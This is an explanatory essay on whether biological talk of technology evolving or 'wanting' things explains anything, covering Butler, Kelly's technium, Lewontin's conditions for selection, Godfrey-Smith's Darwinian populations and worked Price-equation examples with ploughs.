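# Does it explain anything to say that technology evolves or wants things?

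## What do people mean when they say technology evolves or wants something?

Since the mid-nineteenth century, writers have described technology in biological terms. They have written that machines evolve, that one device descends from another, that technology as a whole grows like an organism, and that it wants or seeks certain outcomes. The same language now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers mean a definite process that others could look for and fail to find. Others are retelling in biological terms what inventors, firms and customers did. Both groups often use the same wording, so readers have to work out which claim a writer is making before asking whether it is true.

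### Butler's machines and Kelly's technium

The comparison between technology and evolution appeared soon after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic*. Owners fit a new rig or rudder, choose the best sort for each use and let the old ones wear out, so the primordial boat becomes the scow, the skiff and the sloop. This may be the first such analogy in print, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce. Gray was careful to write "if boats could engender". Boats can't reproduce, and in his example people make all the changes and choices.

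In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, proposed that a "mechanical kingdom" had arisen beside the animal and vegetable ones. He traced it from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. Human use, he wrote, has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. His example was the watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, had been shrinking for some years, and might one day drive the clock to extinction. He granted that machines still depended entirely on people to reproduce, but he predicted that they would come to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

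It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. He put an expanded version into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called the theory "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun", and then used it to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. He had a motive for disclaiming it, since some critics had read the chapters as mockery of Darwin. He had also kept returning to the idea, and in 1865 had reversed it by describing machines as extra limbs of the human body instead of a rival species. Even if he was joking, the theory contains at least one hypothesis that can be checked, which is that people's use decides which machines persist.

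Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, meant it seriously when he said that technology wants things. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he called the whole interconnected system of technology the "technium", and included art, law, social institutions and the patent system as well as hardware. He compared it to "a very complex organism that often follows its own urges". Anticipating the objection that a toaster can't want anything, Kelly explained that he did not believe the technium was conscious. By its wants he meant tendencies, urges and trajectories, like those of a bacterium that drifts towards food without being aware of its needs. As evidence that the technium has some autonomy, he listed five marks: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of its own goals and self-improvement. He conceded that no technological system shows all of them. Communication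 networks repair themselves but do not reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but do not improve themselves.

This definition doesn't require consciousness, but it leaves nearly everything else open. In a post on his blog, The Technium, Kelly likened technology's wants to those of a large machine that "wants" to stall under certain conditions. But a bacterium changes course when the food is somewhere else, whereas the machine does nothing to bring about a stall, even after its operator has prevented one. In the same post Kelly counted as technology's "agenda" whatever the electrical devices of every civilisation in the galaxy would have in common, because physics leaves engineers only a few workable designs. That is a limit on what anyone can build, and one can state it without mentioning urges. Much of the argument over the book arises because "tendency" covers all three cases.

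The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne criticised Kelly's account of evolution in a review for the *New York Times* (2010). Kelly holds that life moves towards complexity, diversity and specialisation, and that technology continues the movement. Coyne replied that no law or force pushes evolution in a single direction. Species are on average more complex than they were at the start, but the first organism was simple, so any change in complexity had to be an increase. A large share of life has stayed microbial, and fleas and tapeworms lost organs that their ancestors had. Coyne's blog post *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010) reports that when an interviewer told Kelly on stage that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly blurted out that they were wrong.

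Coyne's objection seriously weakens any argument that infers the direction of technology from the direction of life. Technology might still have a direction with causes of its own, such as economics, marketing and psychology, which Coyne found missing from the book.

David Nye, a historian of technology, raised a different objection in *American Scientist* (2011), that each tool is an inert object until people decide whether and how to use it. Kelly agrees about single tools. In *What Does Technology Want?* (2010), an episode of the radio programme Radiolab, he allowed that a spoon wants nothing. He claimed only that the "superorganism" of all technologies together has an agenda, as one might say of an ant colony but not of a single ant. The inertness of each tool therefore does not refute him. Nye's other objection seems stronger to me.

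He called the technium a concept so broad that it "can define nothing". In the radio conversation, Kelly included people in the superorganism, along with roads, factories and telephones. If people are parts of the technium, their wants are among its wants, so "the technium wants more choice" may be true only because shoppers want more choice.

### Four readings of one sentence

Readers disagree about what the title of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* means. Joseph Reagle, in a review of the book, took Kelly to mean it literally, "or nearly so", and described the technium as something that seeks its own advancement. Akshat Rathi, in a *Chemistry World* review also titled *What technology wants*, took it to mean that technological advances are somewhat predictable. These are separate claims, and people make at least two others. They are easier to tell apart with a simpler example, "Phones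 want to get thinner", which is close to what Butler wrote about watches.

Most people who say that technology evolves or wants something are talking about what people do and want. If they say phones "want" to be thin, for example, they mean that buyers like thin phones, managers know or believe this, and engineers do what the managers ask. In such cases "want" is harmless shorthand, because the speaker can say who wants it if asked.

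A speaker might instead mean selection, which is change in a population that happens because some variants are copied or kept more often than others as a result of their differences. Suppose ten phone models are on sale, five of them 8 mm thick and five 10 mm, so the average is 9 mm. The next year, the makers replace them with ten new models, seven copying the thin design and three the thick one, because the thin one sold better. The average falls to 8.6 mm, although nobody has altered either design. Now suppose that the makers instead shave 0.4 mm off each of the original ten models. The average again falls to 8.6 mm, but neither design has become more common, so there has been no selection among the models. Phones can therefore get steadily thinner without selection, which requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, the conditions that the biologist Richard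 Lewontin set out.

Calling thinness a goal is a different claim. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from different starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. Kelly describes a robot, PR2, that looks for a power socket to recharge its batteries and takes another route if a person blocks its path. For thinness to be a goal in this sense, phones would have to become thin again after something made them thicker. If a new rule forced makers to use thicker batteries, for example, screens and casings would have to get thinner until the phone was as thin as before. Even then, we would need to find out what caused the correction. If engineers made it to meet a target set by their manager, the goal would belong to the manager and not to the technology.

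Finally, the speaker may be reporting a trend or asserting a law. We can measure that phones became thinner over some years, but those measurements alone don't support the much stronger claim that phones must keep getting thinner. In *Kelly's What Technology Wants* (2012), Jason Collins objected that Kelly appeals to evolution to make a broad tendency look like a law without exceptions. Coyne's point about simple organisms applies here too. If the earliest phones were about as thick as anybody would carry, most changes in thickness had to be reductions, whether or not anything favoured thin phones.

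More than one of these claims can be true. Buyers may like thin phones, which may lead makers to copy thin designs, and that copying may produce the trend. But a chart showing phones getting thinner fits all of these claims about equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer any one.

### An organism is not a population

Kelly moves freely between calling technology an organism and saying that it evolves, but these are different claims. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in October 2010, he invited his audience to think of technologies as if they were species, and also as if they were a superorganism. An organism is one individual that develops. An acorn becomes an oak because its own parts grow and specialise, and no rival acorn has to fail for this to happen. Evolution by selection requires a population. Oaks as a species can change while no single oak changes in the relevant respect,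 provided that some kinds of oak leave more seedlings than others. Selection could therefore act on Butler's clocks and watches, which form a population, but not on Kelly's technium, which is a single thing.

The comparison with the bacterium fails because selection did not produce the technium's supposed urges. Bacteria move towards food because, over a very long time, those that did so left more descendants than those that did not. But there has only ever been one technium, as Kelly himself points out on his blog, so there were no others for it to outcompete. Kelly could answer that feedback among the parts produces the tendencies without selection, and he does appeal to feedback. He would then have to show which feedback produces which tendency, and comparing the technium to a bacterium would not help him do that.

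Prediction runs into the same difficulty. Kelly suggests projecting technology's long history forward, much as one might guess the next stage of a growing creature. He admits that this method works for a worm and fails for a caterpillar, but the problem is more serious than he allows. People know what caterpillars turn into because they have watched other caterpillars, but nobody has watched another technium develop.

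People also tend to use evidence for one claim to support the other. On Radiolab, Kelly cited Niles Eldredge, an expert on trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. Eldredge also collects cornets and has drawn family trees of them using the techniques he uses on fossils. The two sets of trees look rather alike. That resemblance bears on whether cornets descend from one another with modification, but not on whether all technology together forms a body with an agenda. Both could be true, since a body contains populations of cells, but each would need its own evidence. In *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (2023), an essay largely friendly to the book, Jeannette Cooperman called the step from one connected system to an organic one Kelly's "biggest leap".

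### When such a sentence explains something

A sentence can be true without explaining anything. *Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species with perfect accuracy without explaining why the bird develops or behaves as it does. Philosophers disagree about what is missing. One answer, which Jim Woodward (1997) worked out, is that an explanation shows how the conditions determine which of several possible outcomes occurs, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different.

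A statement about technology is only a description, however vivid, unless it helps answer why one thing happened instead of another or what intervention would have changed the outcome.

The "something else" needs spelling out, because the relevant cause depends on the alternative. If someone asks why phones became thinner instead of staying as they were, the answer may be that buyers preferred thin ones. But buyers might have liked thin phones all along, so explaining why the change happened in one decade and not the one before may require looking at batteries and chips.

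An intervention here means changing the suspected cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. Suppose thin phones sell better because buyers like thinness. If shops could hide each phone's thickness while price, weight and battery life stayed the same, thin models should lose their advantage. If the shops also cut the price of thick phones, we would learn little about taste from the result. The claim must predict a definite result, even if nobody can carry out the experiment.

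An explanation can pass the test without including every detail. The encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. The entry also describes the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that an explanation should leave out whatever made no difference. For example, the exact way a rock struck a window may affect how the glass broke but not whether it broke. This view can work in Kelly's favour. If another inventor would have produced the same device within the year, an explanation of why the device exists should leave out the actual inventor and cite something less personal instead.

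"Phones got thinner because they want to" fails on both questions. Had phones grown thicker, the speaker could just as well have said that they want to be thick. Kelly holds that the "conceptual essence" of an invention is inevitable but the specific invention is not. Coyne found the same weakness in this position, which he thought too general for anyone to disprove. Kelly's list of what technology wants has this weakness too. It includes efficiency, complexity, specialisation and freedom, and Nye doubted that these go together. If they conflict, almost any outcome will satisfy one of them.

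Nye warned that people who believe technology has its own agenda will see little point in regulating it. They would be right if nothing anyone did could have changed the result. That is a factual question about each case, and saying that technology "wants" something does not help answer it.

### Metaphor, model and literal claim

Darwin had the same trouble with "natural selection". Asa Gray objected to the phrase in 1857, before the *Origin* was published, because it seemed to imply an agent who selects. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, Darwin replied that he needed a shorthand for the idea that slight variations useful to an individual in the struggle for life tend to be preserved and inherited. In 1860 he told the geologist Charles Lyell that he would use "natural preservation" if he were starting again, but he kept the old term. Darwin Online's comparison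 of the editions shows that in the third, published in 1861, he admitted the term was literally a misnomer and defended it by comparing it to talk of gravity "ruling" the planets.

Darwin's metaphor of selection can be replaced with a literal account. That account is complete without a selecting agent, and naturalists can check its conditions. Kelly's "want" is harder to replace, because the substitute he offers, "tendency", could mean a goal, a physical constraint or a trend on a chart. He told the Radiolab audience that he uses the word "provocatively and deliberately", partly to prepare people for a day when they make something that really does have wants. That may be a good reason to choose the word, but it isn't evidence that the technium has any wants now.

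Building a model takes more than using a metaphor, because the builder has to state which features of the biological case carry over and which do not. The ten phones above are a small model. They have variants and copying but no genes or mating, and the arithmetic gives a figure that someone could compare with real catalogues. Someone making a literal claim goes further and says that the process is actually happening, that phones are a population in which makers copy some designs more than others because those designs are thin. If the makers in fact did something else, the literal claim is false even if the model is consistent.

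Metaphors can still be useful. Darwin reached the idea of natural selection through an analogy with pigeon and cattle breeding. Butler suggested looking for "rudimentary organs" in machines, feeble and useless parts that survive from some ancestral type, and a historian could search a collection of old machines for them. If such parts turned up, they would be the evidence, and the analogy with animals would only have helped the historian decide where to look. They would be evidence only of descent, not of selection, because a designer who copies an old drawing can leave in a useless part whether or not one design ever outsold another. Butler understood how easily readers overlook such gaps. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described his chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

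## What would have to be true for technology to evolve by selection?

Technology evolves by selection only if it meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) defines inheritance strictly, requiring that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more. Lewontin wrote that a population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

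Lewontin's conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he named cultural inheritance as one that would work. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. A technology can therefore meet the conditions without having DNA, and even when demand is growing so fast that every maker sells out.

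### Correlation is not enough

Suppose the smiths of a region, who can copy a plough by eye, copy sharp ploughs more often than blunt ones this year, and next year copy all ploughs equally. Sharp ploughs become more common, but the copies of popular ploughs are no more popular than the rest, so Lewontin's condition that fitness be inherited is not met. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, makes the same point with tall and short individuals. Lewontin's later version, reprinted in 1985, avoids the problem by requiring only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself.

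That version is also too broad. Suppose the ploughs with red handles stand beside a busy road, where many smiths see them. Handle colour varies, the copies keep it, and red-handled ploughs are copied more often, but not because of their colour. Or suppose the red-handled ploughs are also the sharp ones, and smiths copy them for their sharpness. Sharpness then spreads by selection, and red handles spread only because the sharp ploughs have them.

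Godfrey-Smith excludes redness in both cases because, on his definition, the inherited differences must themselves cause the different rates of reproduction. Someone could test this by repainting the red handles green. If the ploughs still left just as many copies, selection was not acting on colour.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes a definition of selection from a recipe that guarantees change. The recipe also requires that inheritance have no bias in one direction. Without this condition, there may be no change, as in an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon. Wealth varies, children partly inherit it, and richer individuals have more offspring, but many of the offspring end up poorer than their parents, which leaves the next generation exactly as rich as the last.

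Godfrey-Smith's definition covers variants that somebody made on purpose as well as random ones, although he adds that selection may explain less when variants are made on purpose. It does not cover sorting without copying. Owners who scrap their bad ploughs and keep the good ones raise the average quality of their ploughs, and in a loose sense they have selected. Godfrey-Smith counts this as only part of the process until someone copies the ploughs that were kept, though he doesn't think the boundary is sharp.

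### What counts as a copy?

For ploughs to evolve by selection, they would have to have parents. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from the idea that reproduction creates a new individual, mainly through the causal role of particular earlier individuals of the same kind. That rules out growth and things that appear without definite parents. Any parent of a plough would therefore be an earlier plough, not the smith who made it, because smiths and ploughs are different kinds of thing.

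Butler conceded that machines depend on people to reproduce, but this doesn't rule out evolution by selection, since viruses evolve and depend on a cell's machinery to reproduce. Godfrey-Smith calls such things "scaffolded reproducers". The online post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* gives genes and viruses as the clearest examples and memes, or units of culture, as a less clear one. It also doesn't matter that a new plough contains no iron from the old one. Retroviruses such as HIV evolve even though they contribute no material to their offspring, which the infected cell builds.

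It is harder to decide which things to count. People who write about the evolution of technology have at least four candidates.

| Unit | What varies | What counts as a copy | What it inherits from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single artefacts | The shape, weight and sharpness of each plough | A plough that a smith models on an earlier one | The plough that served as the model |
| Designs | Drawings, moulds, specifications | A new design that someone derives from an old one | The designs its maker worked from |
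| Know-how | What each smith knows how to do | The same skill in another person | The people and examples the learner learned from |
| Firms | Methods, products, organisation | A new firm that takes over an older firm's methods | The firm its founders came from |

Treating single artefacts as the things that reproduce works well for hand copying but badly for mass production. A phone inherits nothing from the phone ahead of it on the assembly line, since both come from one design. Biologists have a similar problem with quaking aspens. Thousands of what look like separate trees can grow from a single root system, and botanists have argued for decades about whether plants that spread this way are reproducing or only growing. For phones, the answer affects whether sales count as reproductive success. A model that sells ten million units is successful if each unit counts as offspring, but it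 may have no influence on later designs, while a model that sells badly may pass its layout on to every phone that follows.

Designs are the better unit here, but they don't meet the environment themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the philosopher David Hull's distinction between things that pass on their structure in copies and "interactors", which meet the environment as wholes and so cause some things to be copied more than others. A drawing of a plough passes on its structure when it is copied, while the plough itself is the interactor. A plough's performance therefore affects which drawings spread only if the people who choose drawings find out about it and act on it.

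It is doubtful how much know-how is passed on by copying. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student whose lecturer misspells a word on the board. The student writes it down correctly because she rebuilds the word from what she already knows. Smiths may do something similar. If every smith who understood the local soil arrived at the same curve for the blade, whatever plough he started from, blades would look alike from one generation to the next even though no smith had copied the curve. One could test this by giving smiths an oddly curved plough to work from and checking whether they reproduced the oddity, as they would if they were copying, or worked out the usual curve afresh.

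Firms mostly grow rather than reproduce. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* lists as marginal cases of natural selection empires and human societies, which grow at different rates but don't have clear moments of reproduction. A firm that doubles its staff is in the same position. A firm founded by people who left an older one and took its methods with them is closer to an offspring. But often an existing firm adopts a rival's method, and no new firm is created. The nearest biological parallel is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins fold the same way. Godfrey-Smith calls it "very dubious" as a case of reproduction. When a method spreads like this, it is simpler to treat the method as what reproduces and the firm as its host.

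The choice of unit can reverse the verdict on what succeeded. In *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, Abrantes sets out Godfrey-Smith's distinction between populations of people who have cultural traits and populations of the traits themselves, each of which also has a version made up of groups or bundles. People reproduce by having children, while traits reproduce when somebody else takes them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, a trait can spread even though it lowers the reproductive success of those who have it, because people learn from peers and authority figures as well as parents. For example, a plough that exhausts the soil might spread through a region while the families who use it dwindle, so anyone who calls it "fit" has to say whether they mean the plough or the farmers.

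### More Darwinian and less Darwinian

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree. He places every population in an imaginary "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are features that affect how selection works. Some regions contain paradigm cases, in which selection can build new and useful structures, and others contain marginal cases, which barely or only partly meet the minimal conditions. In a review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, O'Connor (2012) lists five dimensions and notes that Godfrey-Smith considers the list incomplete. Godfrey-Smith uses three of the five to separate the paradigm cases from the rest.

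Fidelity of copying, which he labels H, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. If smiths work from hearsay, each new plough differs so much from its model that a good design is lost before it can spread. Offspring only have to be more like their parents than like randomly chosen members of the earlier generation, so fidelity need not be high in absolute terms.

The second dimension, C, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary terrain where each point is a possible design and its height is how successful that design is. When the landscape is smooth, a slightly different plough does slightly better or worse, so the population can climb in small steps. A small change can be ruinous on a rugged landscape, and a population may get stuck on a low peak because every path to a higher one leads down first. Computer programs are near the rugged end if the changes are random,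 because one wrong character can stop the whole program from working.

The third, S, measures how far differences in success depend on a thing's own features. An animal may die because its legs are short or because lightning strikes it, and only the first kind of death depends on the animal's features. Suppose one phone outsells another because its maker signed an exclusive contract with the largest network. If the rival's maker had signed it instead, the rival would have sold more. That population scores low on S, and an explanation of the winner's success that mentions only its screen and battery is mistaken.

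O'Connor's other two dimensions are the abundance of variation and the strength of competition, meaning how much one individual's reproductive success affects another's. Variation is easy to find in technology. According to The Montreal Review's *Cultural Evolution*, the United States alone has 7.7 million patented items. But a corkscrew and a vaccine are not variants of one another, so the total is a poor measure of how many designs compete for the same job. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. Lewontin's bacteria, which do not compete for food, are compatible with this view because he meant them only to show how little selection requires. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on a further dimension, the extent to which intelligent agents direct the process. In their view, more direction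 makes the process less paradigmatically Darwinian.

It is hard to score a population on these dimensions. O'Connor imagines one population whose whole landscape is moderately smooth and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. Both could have the same average smoothness, though selection would work quite differently in them. Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is a "heuristic device" and that rough scores, perhaps only high and low, may be the best available. O'Connor answers that rough scores don't help here, because it isn't obvious which population should get the high one. So it would be meaningless to say that a technology is "70 per cent Darwinian". The dimensions are still useful as questions to ask about a case, and a single bad answer, as with the phone and its contract, can be enough to defeat a particular explanation.

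### Trees and tangles

In paradigm cases of evolution by selection, each individual inherits its characteristics from a few parents in the previous generation, so lines of descent branch like a tree and stay separate. Inheritance can also run sideways, between members of the same generation, or obliquely, from older individuals who are not the parents. Boudry and Friederich point out that sideways transfer of genes is especially common among bacteria and similar organisms and also occurs in plants and animals. Sideways inheritance is everywhere in human culture, for example when companies borrow ideas from competitors. A smith may copy the blade of one neighbour's plough, the wheel of another's and the handle of a cart.

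Sideways borrowing makes selection harder to trace, but selection can still occur. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle 2020) describes an imaginary population in which each singer learns from five others. Selection can still be traced there because it is possible to say who influenced whom and by how much. The difficulty arises when those influences can't be separated, and Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's view that something with too many parents has no parents at all. In one of Nettle's examples, two colleagues pass a theory back and forth, each correcting the other, until neither colleague's version is the ancestor of the other's. Similarly, a song may owe something to nearly every earlier song in the community, as well as to films and factory noise.

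A historian can sometimes find a clean tree by tracing a single part. The blades in a region might form one even where whole ploughs do not. But how often a blade is copied depends partly on the wheels and handles that smiths happened to combine with it, so the blade scores lower on S than the whole plough.

### The Price equation

Even when the unit is settled and the parents are known, a change in a population may have more than one source. An equation that the geneticist George Price devised splits the change into two parts. Take the ploughs in a region as the parents and the ploughs that smiths model on them as the offspring. Then:

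Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is a parent plough's score on some test of how well it works, and z̄ is the average score of all the parents.
- Δz̄ is the average score of the offspring minus the average score of the parents.
- w is the plough's fitness, which here means the number of copies smiths make of it, and w̄ is the average number of copies per parent.
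- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and score. For each parent, take the amount by which w exceeds w̄, multiply it by the amount by which z exceeds z̄, and average the results. It is positive if better ploughs tend to get more copies.
- Δz, without the bar, is the average score of a plough's copies minus the plough's own score.
- E means the average over all the parents, so E(wΔz) counts each plough's alteration in proportion to the number of its copies.

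The first term is the part due to selection. The second is the part due to alteration during copying, which Nettle calls average transmission.

Suppose half the ploughs are weak and score 10, and half are strong and score 20, so the average is 15. Smiths copy each weak plough once and each strong plough three times, which makes the average number of copies 2. A weak plough is 1 below average in copies and 5 below in score, and a strong plough is 1 above and 5 above. Both products are 5, so the covariance is 5, and dividing by the average number of copies gives 2.5. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the average rises from 15 to 17.5, all by selection. Counting the ploughs directly gives the same average, because there are now three that score 20 for every one that scores 10.

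If every smith also improves the design by 4 points while copying it, the selection term is still 2.5. The average of 1 × 4 and 3 × 4 is 8, and dividing that by 2 gives a second term of 4. The new average is 21.5, with 2.5 points of the increase from selection and 4 from redesign.

In another region with the same ploughs, smiths copy every plough twice and improve each copy by 6.5. Every plough has the same number of copies, so the covariance is zero and there is no selection, but the average still rises to 21.5.

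Other combinations are possible, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Copies of each weak plough | Copies of each strong plough | Change to each copy | Due to selection | Due to redesign | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +2.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 3 | +4 | +2.5 | +4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +6.5 | 0 | +6.5 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 1 | +9 | −2.5 | +9 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 15 |

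A trend alone cannot show selection. The average could have risen from 15 to 21.5 whether selection helped the better ploughs, had no effect or worked against them. An average that stays at 15, as in the last row, doesn't show that selection was absent either.

To tell whether smiths favoured the strong ploughs, a historian has to know which ploughs they copied, because every new plough's score could be the same either way. If smiths copy the strong kind more often and add 4 points to each copy, a quarter of the new ploughs score 14 and the rest score 24. Smiths who copied every plough twice could get the same scores if they raised both copies of each strong plough to 24, and made one copy of each weak plough a 14 and the other a 24.

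Nettle reached the same conclusion by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations. In all three versions of the simulation, songs became steadily more predictable and so easier to learn. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs and forgot even more. The three curves look almost identical. Nettle argues that biologists can usually infer selection from a lasting trend because genetic copying is faithful and mutation is random with respect to function, which keeps the second term near zero. Human copying rarely has either property, and people who copy a machine usually want to make a better one.

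Experimenters have separated the two terms for some cultural traits. In transmission chains, each person reproduces a story or rhythm for exactly one successor, so selection cannot occur. Regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms still emerge within a few rounds. Nettle also describes a study by Eriksson and Coultas, who recorded which stories people chose to read and, separately, how people altered the stories they passed on. Both steps favoured disgusting content. For a technology, the equivalent evidence would be records of which designs engineers started from and what they changed.

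The equation only redescribes a change that has already happened, so it can't predict the next generation of ploughs. Nor does it identify causes. The red handles by the busy road would give a positive covariance between redness and copies. Nettle counts any such covariance as selection, whereas Godfrey-Smith requires the trait to have caused the difference in copying. Godfrey-Smith's requirement is the right one for anyone who wants to know what could have changed the outcome, because painting the handles red would not have sold more ploughs.

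Sometimes there is no single correct way to split the change between selection and redesign. Suppose smiths copy the weak kind once and the strong kind three times, but improve only the copies of the strong kind, by 4 points each. The average rises by 5.5. The equation above assigns 2.5 of this to selection and 3 to redesign. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version that compares the number of copies with the scores of the copies instead of the scores of the parents, and this assigns 3.5 to selection and 2 to redesign. The two versions differ by 1 point because the ploughs that smiths improved were also the ones they copied most. Godfrey-Smith thinks neither version is better in principle.

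Ploughs that improve without selection have still evolved in a broader sense, so the claim that ploughs evolved may be true without implying selection. Claidière and colleagues call a population evolutionary if its makeup at one time depends largely on its earlier makeup, and they treat selection as a special case. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, discusses models of cultural change that are evolutionary in this sense but don't assume selection among cultural items, and questions how much these models add to the explanation.

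### Progress, direction and selfishness

A technology that meets the conditions does not necessarily improve. Fitness in the equation is the number of copies made, whatever their quality. If the weak ploughs are cheaper and smiths copy them three times as often as the strong ones, exact copying lowers the average from 15 to 12.5, and selection causes this fall just as it caused the earlier rise. Selection can also leave a population unchanged. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, individuals of middling height leave the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short and some are tall, so the mix of heights stays the same even though selection acts in every generation.

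Selection does not guarantee a fixed direction either, because an advantage lasts only as long as the circumstances that create it. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. With a chemical present that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled its numbers in 2 minutes, while the original type took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A plough that spreads on heavy clay may likewise stop spreading when farmers move to sandy ground. If ploughs changed in one direction for two centuries, selection among them is at best half of the explanation, and the other half is whatever kept the same kind of plough ahead for so long.

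The conditions also don't determine which traits spread, so they do not imply that those traits will be selfish or aggressive. Boudry and Friederich make this point against an argument about AI, but it holds for anything that people breed or build. Breeders who select for docility get docile animals. These animals are tame even though their genes for docility are "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread by whatever means get them copied.

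## Does selection still explain anything when designers choose on purpose?

In the plough example, selection raised the average score because smiths copied strong ploughs more often than weak ones. Sceptics who raise the redundancy objection can accept the arithmetic and agree that technology meets Lewontin's conditions, but they doubt that we learn anything by pointing this out. Farmers wanted strong ploughs, and smiths could tell which ones were strong, so they made more of them. To the sceptics, anyone who knows this already knows why the average rose, and "selection" is only another name for what the farmers and smiths decided.

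Designers' purposes make the objection harder to answer. In directed variation, people deliberately make new variants that they expect to work better. A smith might reshape a blade, for example, because he expects it to cut clay better. His reason seems to explain the new shape without selection.

### Penrose, Fracchia and Lewontin

The economist Edith Penrose made this objection in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). She was criticizing Kenneth Boulding, who had compared social forms to organisms, and Armen Alchian, who had compared competition between firms to natural selection. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* recounts that Penrose accepted analogies that merely enliven a dull analysis but objected to those that are supposed to explain something. An analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common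 that an explanation of one at least partly explains the other. She thought that the analogy between firms and organisms fails this requirement because businesspeople intentionally try to make profits, and a theory that leaves this out omits a main cause of what firms do.

She was especially critical of comparing innovations to chance mutations. She thought the comparison left innovations unexplained, and that they are easy to understand once we treat them as deliberate attempts to do something.

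Penrose's argument shows that motives help explain why firms try new things, which is a good reason not to describe inventions as accidents. It is less damaging to selection, which can act on variants that people made on purpose. Suppose two firms try equally hard to make a profit, and one lasts while the other goes bankrupt. The wish for profit can't explain the difference, because both firms' owners had it. Showing that motives also determine which new things survive would take a further argument.

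Penrose also worried about the political effect of biological analogies. She wrote that they surround the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability", and so distract people from human decisions, ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business the survival of the fittest and compared it to a prize rose that grows only if the early buds around it are sacrificed. The example supports her point more than his, because a gardener has to remove the buds. Late in life Penrose became friendlier to evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion. But her warning about inevitability doesn't depend on rejecting selection, because someone can show that a process is selective and still ask who could have changed its conditions.

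Lewontin himself came to doubt that his conditions were of much use to historians. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia complained that models of cultural selection rest on makeshift assumptions about how people acquire culture and why some parts of it outlast others. They questioned whether replacing history with the metaphor of evolution does anything useful. A historian of ploughs, for example, could object that once she has found out which farmers adopted the strong plough, from whom, and under what pressure from landlords and soil, saying that it "had higher fitness" only summarizes her findings.

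The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that evolutionary theory has shown explanations of unique events to be compatible with explanations by general principles, for cultures as well as species. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks historians must choose between the two. It doesn't answer the charge of redundancy, because two explanations can be compatible even when one adds nothing.

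### Why a variant is fitter, and what follows if it is

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate, as the philosopher Elliott Sober does, why people find an idea attractive from what happens to a population once they do. Sober (1998), in *Evolutionary theory and social science*, observes that models of cultural evolution rest on a conditional statement: if a culture contains alternative ideas, and people tend to find some more attractive than others, then the mix of ideas will change. The "if" part takes the attraction for granted.

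Sober's main example in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* is the fall in family size in nineteenth-century Europe. In Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to about two. He describes how the geneticists Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled the change as two selection processes that worked against each other. The new habit was much less fit in the narrow biological sense, because women who adopted it had fewer babies, but it spread because women took up the idea readily enough for selection among ideas to overwhelm biological selection.

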